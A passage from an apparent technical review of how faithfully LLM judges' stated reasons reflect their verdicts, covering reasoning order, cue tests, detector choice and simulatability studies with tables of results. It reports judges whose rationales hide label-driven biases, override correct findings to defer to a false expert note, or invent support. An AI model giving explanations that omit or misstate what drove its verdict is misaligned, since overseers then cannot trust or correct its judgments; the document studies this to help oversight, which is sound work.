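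These results do not contradict the ones that favoured the verdict first, because a long comparison by a model trained to reason may improve a verdict when two sentences of justification do not. The compute figures are not directly comparable. The figure of 1.82 includes all the arithmetic, even that for reading the prompt, which both modes have to do. The comparison of 10 tokens with 150 includes only the output, which makes the difference look larger.

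*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that telling judges to give only a verdict, with no explanation, generally made them less consistent even on easy comparisons, including many strong models. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

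*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) treats the choice as a trade between accuracy and tokens, and defines the benefit of reasoning as

ΔAccuracy = Acc(reasoning) − Acc(no reasoning)

When a judge has only two possible verdicts, this difference depends entirely on the cases where the two modes disagree. If they disagree on a share d of cases, and the reasoning mode is right in a share q of those, then

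ΔAccuracy = d · (2q − 1)

If verdicts given with and without prior reasoning differ in 10% of cases, and the reasoned verdict is right in 70% of those, reasoning first raises accuracy by 4 points. In the other 90%, the operator has paid for reasoning that didn't change the verdict. The researchers found that picking the better mode for each case offers less potential gain as models get larger, because larger models already judge well without reasoning.

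### Whether reasons written first are more faithful

An overseer might accept the extra resources needed to get reasons first if those reasons gave a truer account of the verdict. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse here. Causal faithfulness requires the verdict to depend on the written reasons, so only reasons written before the verdict can have it. Reasons written afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg simply call faithfulness. The experiments by Siegel, Heess and colleagues measure explanatory faithfulness.

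The researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and run the model again. If the verdict changes, the word affected it, and a faithful explanation should mention that word. In one example from their later work, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. It gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish".

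Counting such omissions is not enough, because a model could avoid them all by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore test whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They measure a word's influence by how far it shifts the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If x is the input and x′ is the input with the added word, the shift is

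TVD = ½ · Σᵥ |P(v | x) − P(v | x′)|

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A score of 0 means mentions carry no information about the word's influence.

In the 2024 experiments, each prompt to a Llama 2 model contained 20 examples with human-written explanations, followed by the question. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), answer commonsense questions with five options (ECQA), and pick the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE).

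| Task | Parameters | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, reasons first | CCT, verdict first | CCT, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7 billion | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| e-SNLI | 13 billion | 67.1% | 55.5% | 0.227 | 0.189 |
| e-SNLI | 70 billion | 85.5% | 74.9% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 7 billion | 54.1% | 55.2% | 0.047 | 0.065 |
| ECQA | 13 billion | 68.0% | 71.4% | 0.055 | 0.036 |
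| ECQA | 70 billion | 79.7% | 77.8% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 7 billion | 55.2% | 52.4% | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| ComVE | 13 billion | 75.6% | 75.8% | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| ComVE | 70 billion | 97.7% | 98.5% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Verdict-first explanations scored higher in five of the nine rows. The better order depended mostly on the task. At every size, explanations scored higher with the verdict first on e-SNLI and with the reasons first on ComVE. Writing the reasons first also lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by more than 10 points.

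Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, repeated the comparison with 75 models from 13 families, using 20,000 inserted words for each of the same three tasks. The paper lists open-weight models ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Its simplified metric, phi-CCT, records only whether the verdict changed, so it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable. It accounts for 92% of the variation in the original CCT.

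Both correlations have a weakness that affects how to read their scores. Write TPR for the share of influential words that the explanations mention, FPR for the share of uninfluential words they mention, and k for the ratio of influential to uninfluential words. Then

phi-CCT = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √[(k · TPR + FPR) · (k · (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

On ComVE, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B's verdict. At that rate, even if explanations mentioned 90% of influential words and only 10% of the others, the correlation between influence and mention would be about 0.30. If influential words were as common as uninfluential ones, the same explanations would give a correlation of 0.80. A low correlation can therefore occur because the inserted words rarely changed the verdict.

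To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues introduced F-AUROC. They ask for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no length instruction, and plot TPR against FPR for each. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 when mentions carry no information about influence and 1 when they perfectly separate influential words from the rest. F-AUROC also makes the two orders easier to compare, because writing reasons first tends to make a model more confident in its verdict, which changes how often an inserted word alters that verdict.

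Larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations, and so did models that were better at the tasks. Putting the reasons first did not make explanations more faithful, and it typically did not raise accuracy. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models could do well on these tasks without reasoning in advance, so the explanation had little effect on the verdict. If they are right, order could matter more for judgments that require a model to reason first, such as checking a long proof. Their experiments did not include such tasks.

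They also doubt that high scores always come from accurate self-description. When a problem has one natural solution, a competent model that has learned to write what people find plausible will often name the right factor anyway. Overseers are most concerned about real causes that people would reject, such as a judge favouring the longer answer, and inserting random adjectives into commonsense questions provides little evidence about those. The test also looks for the inserted word or its stem, so it misses synonyms and counts an explanation as mentioning the word even if it calls the word irrelevant.

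### Matching the order to the job

For high-volume filtering, the verdict should usually come first. The operator can generate no rationale at all for most cases and send the uncertain ones to a judge that reasons. If a quick verdict costs c₁, a reasoned one costs c₂, and the operator passes on a share p of cases, the average cost is

C = c₁ + p · c₂

If a first judge uses 10 output tokens per case and passes a fifth of the cases to a second judge that uses 150, the average is 40 tokens per case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this arrangement, using a model that returns a verdict without any text as the first judge and the best available LLM judge as the second. On six sets of cases, the combination cost between 5.7% and 48.2% as much as using the LLM judge throughout, and its accuracy ranged from 1.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

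The saving depends on the quick model being uncertain when it is wrong. The same researchers compared 84 errors that the quick model had made with high confidence against the combined verdict of three LLM judges set to medium or high reasoning effort. The combined verdict matched the wrong answer every time, so sending those cases on would have cost more and corrected none of them.

A tight token limit can also make a quick filter fail. *SLMJury* (2026) compared verdicts limited to 10 tokens with reasoned verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens. Models that always reason before answering used up the 10 tokens on reasoning and returned no verdict. An operator should check how the software records a missing verdict, since a filter that treats it as "safe" would let everything through.

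In contested cases, the better default is for the judge to give reasons before the verdict, provided it is capable and has room to reason at length. Evidence from Jayarao and colleagues suggests that hard comparisons benefit most. The second judge should not see the first verdict, because that verdict would influence its reasoning and it might simply defend it. The overseer also has to check the factual claims in the reasons, since a false claim can change the outcome when reasons come first.

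An audit of past verdicts has to keep the system's original order of reasons and verdict. If the auditor asks a verdict-first judge to reason before answering, the judge produces a new verdict, and its reasons don't explain the old one, even if the two verdicts match. The auditor can instead supply the stored verdict, ask for a rationale, and mark it as a post-commitment explanation. The auditor can then run the case separately with reasons first as a second opinion. Cases where the two verdicts disagree are the ones to check first. But because judges can confidently make the same mistake, people should also label a random sample of the cases where the verdicts agree.

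## Checking whether the reasons mention what moved the verdict

A cue test works like the random-adjective test by Siegel and colleagues, but it changes a detail that could plausibly bias a judge, such as a label naming the author. If the verdict changes and no rationale mentions the detail, the stated reasons are at best incomplete.

### Running a cue test

For a judge that compares two answers, the test has four steps:

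1. Collect pairs of answers and keep their wording fixed throughout.
2. Attach a cue to each answer, such as a date, and make a second version of each pair with the cues swapped.
3. Run the judge on both versions. The share of pairs on which it picks a different answer is the verdict shift rate.
4. Read the rationales for the pairs where the verdict changed. The share in which a rationale gives the cue as a reason is the cue acknowledgment rate.

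The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They added biasing features to prompts and found that the models' reasoning rarely mentioned them, even when the features had changed the answer.

In an example with invented numbers, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair dated 2025 and the other 1950, and then compares them again with the dates swapped.

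| Outcome | Pairs | Pairs where one rationale cites the date |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever answer is dated 2025 | 26 | 7 |
| Picks whichever answer is dated 1950 | 6 | 1 |
| Picks the same answer both times | 68 | 2 |

The verdict changed on 32 pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 32%. A rationale cited the date on 8 of those pairs, so the cue acknowledgment rate is 25%. On the other 24, an overseer would have read only about qualities of the answers. If one answer in each pair is better, the judge gave a wrong verdict on each of the 32 pairs, because it reached opposite verdicts on the same texts.

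Some of these changes may be chance, since a judge can give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. The tester can estimate how often by running one version twice. McNemar's test compares the changes in the two directions:

χ² = (26 − 6)² / (26 + 6) = 12.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so this judge does favour the later date.

The same results can also yield much lower figures. Subtracting the changes in one direction from those in the other gives a net shift of 20 points instead of 32%. Counting mentions across all 200 rationales, including those for verdicts that did not change, gives an acknowledgment rate of 5% instead of 25%. An overseer who reads a published rate needs to know which calculation produced it.

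### Labels on explanations and stories

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They used six families of cues: the text's source (human, expert, language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), and descriptions of its author as old or young, male or female, Black or white, and educated or uneducated. The judges had to give the number of the better text and then a brief reason, so every rationale was a post-commitment explanation.

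An earlier, smaller study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested how source and date labels affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the later date and 42% when it had the earlier one. None of the rationales from either model mentioned a label.

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the net shift, which here is 30 points. They also average acknowledgment over all rationales. The table below gives the 2026 results for the two cues with the largest effects. Shifts are in percentage points and favour the later date or the educated author.

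| Judge | Date: shift on stories | Date: acknowledged on ELI5 | Date: acknowledged on stories | Education: shift on stories | Education: acknowledged on ELI5 | Education: acknowledged on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% | 8 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 0% | 1% | 19 | 3.5% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 46% | 0% | 35 | 58% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 57% | 5% | 74 | 76% | 13% |
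| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% | 65 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 46 | 7% | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference for stories dated 2025 is the clearest case of unreported influence. At least 71 of its 100 verdicts changed with the date, and no rationale mentioned the date. For Qwen3's preference for educated authors, the averages give a lower bound. At least 74 verdicts changed, and 26 of the 200 rationales (13%) mentioned education. Even if each of those 26 belonged to a different pair whose verdict changed, at least 48 of the changed pairs had no rationale that mentioned education.

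Gemma and Qwen3 had net shifts of 37 and 32 points when judging ELI5 answers, but their rationales often mentioned the date, so an overseer who read them could at least have noticed the problem. On LitBench stories, their shifts were nearly as large, and their rationales almost never mentioned the date. Across all cues and judges, the average shift rose from about 18 points on ELI5 to 23 on LitBench, while the acknowledgment rate fell from 10% to 2%.

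Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on unstated shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. Another possible explanation is that a date seems a respectable reason to doubt a factual answer, since scientific knowledge changes, but not to dislike a story. If so, whether judges acknowledge a cue depends on whether it would make a presentable argument, and overseers would get the fewest warnings about the influences that are hardest to defend.

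Gender labels had little effect, with net shifts between about −6 and +4 points, and no rationale mentioned them. Judges should not be faulted for leaving out a cue that had no effect. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of rationales and Gemma in 25%, but their net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. A mention therefore does not establish that the cue moved the verdict.

Net shifts near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which the effect of a label depended on the judge and the document. It reports that Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini rated another text 0.28 lower.

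### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment

The measured acknowledgment rate depends heavily on the detector. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on the reasoning from 10,276 cases in which a reasoning model had switched to an answer suggested by a misleading hint. Keyword patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases they missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

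The gap was widest when the hint was a professor's opinion. The patterns and panel found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude in 53.9%. The choice of detector also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the patterns and panel, but seventh with Claude. An overseer should prefer the stricter criterion, because a rationale can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent checking.

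The tester should search any hidden reasoning separately from the printed rationale. In the 819 cases where GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint, Young found a related keyword in the hidden reasoning 93% of the time but never in the printed answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, count acknowledgments only where the decision changed, since the other cases give no evidence that the cue influenced it. Repeating a detail from the input does not count as an acknowledgment, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does. An overseer may want to tally such dismissals separately, because if the cue did change the verdict, a false denial is more misleading than an omission.

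A rationale may also fail to acknowledge an influence simply because two or three sentences cannot list everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling a model's reasoning many times. With a professor's hint, the acknowledgment rate for a small Gemma model rose to nearly 90% when the researchers allowed 16 samples per case, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Some omissions thus reflect incomplete reporting, while others persist across repeated samples. In both cases, an overseer who receives a single rationale does not learn about the omitted influence.

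### Correcting a false label

A tester can also let a judge reach a verdict with false labels and then correct them. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with judges that compared two summaries of a document. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences from the source. There were five conditions:

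- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the correct labels.
- **Flip:** the labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** official-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** swapped labels for the verdict, then the correct ones.

Judges overwhelmingly preferred language-model summaries to extracted ones, so a real difference in quality could have masked the effect of a label. Most of the experiments therefore used pairs with equal content, made up of two paraphrases by the same language model. In a sample of 100 pairs, one annotator called 94 a tie and the other 92. Because a language model wrote both paraphrases, even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of them.

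The researchers compared three protocols. The direct protocol asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured protocol adds an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-locking protocol, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. The judge must not change these notes afterwards. It scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. The ranges below cover five judges.

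| Protocol | Ties without labels | Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | Shift towards a summary padded with redundant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Structured | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Evidence-locking | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that labels drive both verdicts and explanations, and that locking the evidence first largely prevents this. The difference in revision rates is large, but several features of the study make its cause uncertain.

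When the direct judges saw labels from the start, the presence of labels apparently pushed them towards the summary in the first position, regardless of what the labels stated. Without labels, the judges chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of cases. With labels, they chose it in 75% to 100%, whichever label it carried. The researchers' anchoring score measures how much of the change from the blind verdicts goes towards the option that the label should favour. Direct judges scored the maximum of 1 with correct labels and about 0 with swapped ones, whereas a judge that followed the labels would have scored high both times.

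This makes the revision rates hard to interpret. Zephyr-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 cases with correct labels and in all 1,000 with swapped ones, yet it revised 82% of its verdicts after the correction. The content of the correct labels cannot easily explain those revisions. Models often change their answer when someone questions it, and a correction followed by a request for a new verdict may have had that effect. The study describes no control in which the judge is asked again with the same labels.

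The high rate of ties also complicates the results. A tie is usually right on equal-content pairs, but a judge that always returned a tie would score perfectly on them and be useless. Before adopting evidence-locking, an operator should check that the judge still finds the better summary when there is one. Ties do not explain all of the results, however. With swapped labels, Gemma returned a preference in only 7.7% of cases but revised 22% of its verdicts. If both figures come from the same cases, it must have abandoned some of its ties after the correction.

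The structured protocol's printed template lists the criteria, but its output has only a verdict field followed by an explanation field, with no place for notes or scores. A judge that follows this template still gives its verdict before its explanation, as in the direct protocol. The nearly identical revision rates for the two protocols therefore do not show that reasoning by criteria before a verdict is useless.

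The researchers also compared explanations from cases where the verdict stayed the same, and found that the text changed substantially when labels appeared. They define the distance between two explanations as

δ = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, numerical representations of meaning. The reported averages of 0.75 to 0.81 would require similarities between −0.50 and −0.62, which is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, which the paper also defines. In any case, almost any edit to a prompt can cause a model to reword its answer.

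A more specific measure is whether the explanation moves towards the language of the label. By an automatic comparison of embeddings, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's did so, compared with no more than about 10% from the other three judges. Placebo badges had a similar effect on the more susceptible models. So an overseer who sees the same verdict twice should not assume that the reasons are equally stable.

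The five judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. With 1,000 cases, random sampling would move a rate of 80% by only about 2.5 points either way, so it cannot explain the gap between 76% and 22%. A more important limitation is that the study covers one task, one set of prompts and a single run of each. The protocol is worth trying, but we don't know how much it would help on another task or with a stronger model.

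### When the cue is the judge's own belief

A judge can also favour a text because it matches what the judge learned in training. A tester can check for this by changing the claim while keeping the quality of the argument the same. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. In one example, the sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" received a 6, and the opposite claim received a 1. Neither sentence gives any evidence, and human raters scored both at 1. The average gap between such claims reached 3.4 points, and none of four prompts removed it, including one with an instruction to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement.

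True claims may be more persuasive, so the researchers separated belief from truth by inventing a person, Soriel Anvik, and training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, which shows that belief alone can raise a rating. The experiment does not show that a judge should ignore what it believes to be true, but this task requires it to, because the instruction was to rate only the rhetoric.

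The rationales often contained the evidence against the score. Among bare assertions that had wrongly received at least a 5, the model acknowledged in 88% of cases that evidence was missing but still gave a high score, for example because the claim was a "generally accepted truth". In another 11% it appealed to an unspecified consensus, and in 1% it cited studies that the argument did not contain. An overseer can catch the most common failure without a cue test by comparing the score with what the model concedes in its rationale. But a program that only checks whether a rationale mentions missing evidence would pass these rationales.

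### Judges that can check the evidence

Newer judges can use tools to inspect the work they are grading. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four of these judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on work by software agents. The cue was a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The researchers ran each judge three times with the note and three times without it, and used the majority verdict in each condition to reduce the effect of chance. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that were correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset.

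In one case, a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. A panel of language models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. An overseer can see the error in these cases by reading the record of the judge's work, and loses the best means of catching it by reading only the final verdict. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented support for the note.

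Unlike a placebo badge, an expert's opinion can be relevant, and the note sometimes helped. It overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts but corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Telling Sonnet not to defer to earlier reviews cut these figures to 5% and 12%. Because the note always opposed the judge's own verdict, the instruction raises accuracy in this set-up only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time without the note. Having people decide instead would not remove the problem. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels influenced 505 people judging fallacious arguments more than they influenced three language models.

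### Cues that nobody thought to test

A cue test covers only the cues that someone thought of, and a cue can come from outside the text under review. In *Context Over Content* (2026), changing one sentence about the consequences of the verdict made judges more lenient towards the same 1,520 responses, and their reasoning did not acknowledge it.

Arcuschin and colleagues automate part of the search for unreported influences. A language model reads 30 inputs from a task, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect decisions. The system then generates versions of many more inputs with each attribute strengthened or removed, and uses McNemar's test to check whether the decisions change. The test's threshold becomes stricter as the number of attributes grows. An attribute counts as an unreported influence if it changes decisions and the model being tested cites it in at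 most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Across three tasks and seven models, the search found known influences, such as gender, and some that earlier studies had not covered, such as the formality of an application. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In the rest, it described the same debts as too high or acceptable. These models reasoned before they decided, so putting the reasons first does not guarantee that the reasons include the cause.

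To check the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply 40 particular biases secretly. The system detected 34 of them, but it had a list of the planted biases to test. In ordinary use, it cannot find an influence that the proposing model never suggests. Changing one attribute may also change another, and a reviewer removed 42% of the proposed attributes for that reason.

An overseer can apply the same idea to a single disputed verdict by removing a suspicious label and running the case again, several times if the judge's output varies. If the verdict changes, the overseer should set the original verdict aside and have someone judge the case without the label, even if the rationale mentioned it. If the verdict stays the same, the label probably did not decide the case, but another detail might have. The overseer does not need to name the hidden cause in advance to test whether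 the rationale predicts verdicts on changed inputs.

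## Checking whether the reasons predict verdicts on changed inputs

A rationale that names what a verdict depended on should help its reader predict other verdicts. If a judge fails an essay and gives frequent spelling mistakes as the reason, the reader will expect the essay to pass once someone corrects the spelling. If the corrected essay still fails, the rationale was misleading, and the overseer learns this without having to guess the real cause.

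There are two ways to test whether a system's reasons predict its verdicts on changed inputs. In a simulation test, an observer reads the rationale and predicts the system's verdict on a changed input. In a self-edit test, the system proposes a change to the input that would have altered its verdict, and the overseer runs the changed input to see whether the verdict changes.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

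Simulatability is how well an observer who has read the rationale can predict the system's verdicts on other inputs. The observer can be a person or a model. Each trial uses an original input and a counterfactual input, which is a version with some details changed:

1. Run the system on the original input and record its verdict and rationale.
2. Show the observer both inputs and the original verdict, but not the rationale, and ask for a prediction of the verdict on the counterfactual input.
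3. Add the rationale and ask for the prediction again.
4. Run the system on the counterfactual input and score both predictions.

Step 2 is essential, because an observer can predict many verdicts from the inputs alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the rationale and A₁ is its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

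NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

When accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, so the observer makes a third fewer errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives a similar gain of 0.30, although only three more predictions in a hundred are correct. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the rationale didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse. When A₀ is close to 1, a few predictions can change the gain greatly, so the tester needs many pairs or pairs that are hard to predict.

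The choice of counterfactual inputs also matters. If the change is irrelevant, the verdict will rarely move and there is little to predict. If the change is too large, the test measures something other than the quality of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which no honest explanation of the first answer would mention.

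### Gains on average, with misleading cases

The researchers used existing records to get realistic changes. Six of their seven datasets list people's features, and the model has to predict an outcome such as heart disease, diabetes or an income above $50,000. They paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, tested 18 models on all 7,000, and used five other runs of language models as observers. The table gives average results for some of the 18 models.

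| Model explaining itself | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
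| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain rose steadily with model size within the Qwen family, but the closed models showed no such trend. A good explanation by another model might help almost as much, so a gain does not show that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before reading them, so the figure includes some pairs that were just hard to predict. The result still shows overseers that several readers can agree on what a rationale implies and all be wrong.

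Gains also varied widely around the average, with 42.8% on the diabetes records and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, explanations of moral choices made the observers' predictions worse, and for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma the gain was −30.4%. A further test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low gains of 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The datasets differ in many ways besides their subject, so these results do not prove that models explain ethical judgments less faithfully. But a guard classifier's decisions about harm are more like the dilemmas than like diabetes screening, so its operator should not assume a gain of 30%.

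In one dilemma, a car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which killed the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and reversed its choice after the swap. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted both models' second choices.

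Explanations can also mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000. Its explanation called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but not race or marital status. The model reversed its prediction when the input described her as black and divorced. Because both details changed at once, the reversal does not show which one mattered.

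Across the income data as a whole, highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same. The data therefore do not show that models conceal their use of sensitive attributes, although such cases suggest it. In the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the record of radiation therapy changed as when it stayed the same. The models apparently had more trouble describing their use of technical information than their use of demographic information.

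A model's explanations can help observers predict its verdicts even when those verdicts are often wrong. Gemma 3 27B averaged 49.5% accuracy on the six tasks with known answers, about the same as tossing a coin, but its explanations were among the most informative. In the closed models, explanations helped observers more when the model reported higher confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations, for example, raised observers' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 when it reported medium confidence. But stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Across all 18 models, answers given with high confidence were correct 57% of the time, and the few given with low confidence were correct 68% of the time.

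### The order of answer and explanation

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, but neither the main results nor the appendices separate the two orders. The published gains therefore mix explanations written after the answer with those written before it, which matters to anyone who oversees a system that gives its verdict first. If each order made up half of the cases, GPT-5.2's improvement of 9.6 points could be 9.6 points in both orders, or about 4 points with the answer first and 15 with the explanation first.

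All the models in the study except the Gemma models reason before they print anything, so an explanation printed after the answer may still draw on that reasoning. A guard that returns its label as the first token does no such reasoning, so its operator should run the simulation test on that guard, with the label and explanation in the order it uses in practice.

### What the observer brings

How much a rationale helps depends on the reader. Averaged over the models in the study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the formula above, these are gains of 34% and 23%. Explanations removed a smaller share of the errors made by Gemini 3 Flash, which already predicted better from the inputs alone.

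Part of the benefit came from correcting observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model's verdict stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for observers with one. An explanation can achieve some of this reduction by making the verdict sound firm, without identifying anything the verdict depends on.

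People may gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and predicted the answer to the follow-up first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

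The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national program that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly inferred from it how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations did not cover the condition that the follow-up question had changed. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

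Language models in the same study appeared to benefit far more. Explanations raised a weaker model's average accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. However, these models could decline to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance and suggests that it often declined. Some of its improvement may therefore come from answering more often. The models' predictions also agreed with the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so an operator whose rationales go to human reviewers needs to run the test with such reviewers.

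### Rationales compared with measured influence

An operator can give overseers feature attributions instead of the system's own account. Feature attribution measures which parts of an input influenced an output by altering those parts and recording how the output changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned such measurements into sentences and compared them with the models' own rationales.

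Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, or replied that the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how much the share of exact predictions changed, as a range across the three models.

| Text given to the observer | Change in exact predictions |
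|---|---|
| Chain of thought written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 points |
| Template naming the most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 points |
| Template naming an influential sentence and words | +8.1 to +8.9 points |
| Rationale written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 points |
| Influential evidence rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 points |
| Template naming the most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 points |

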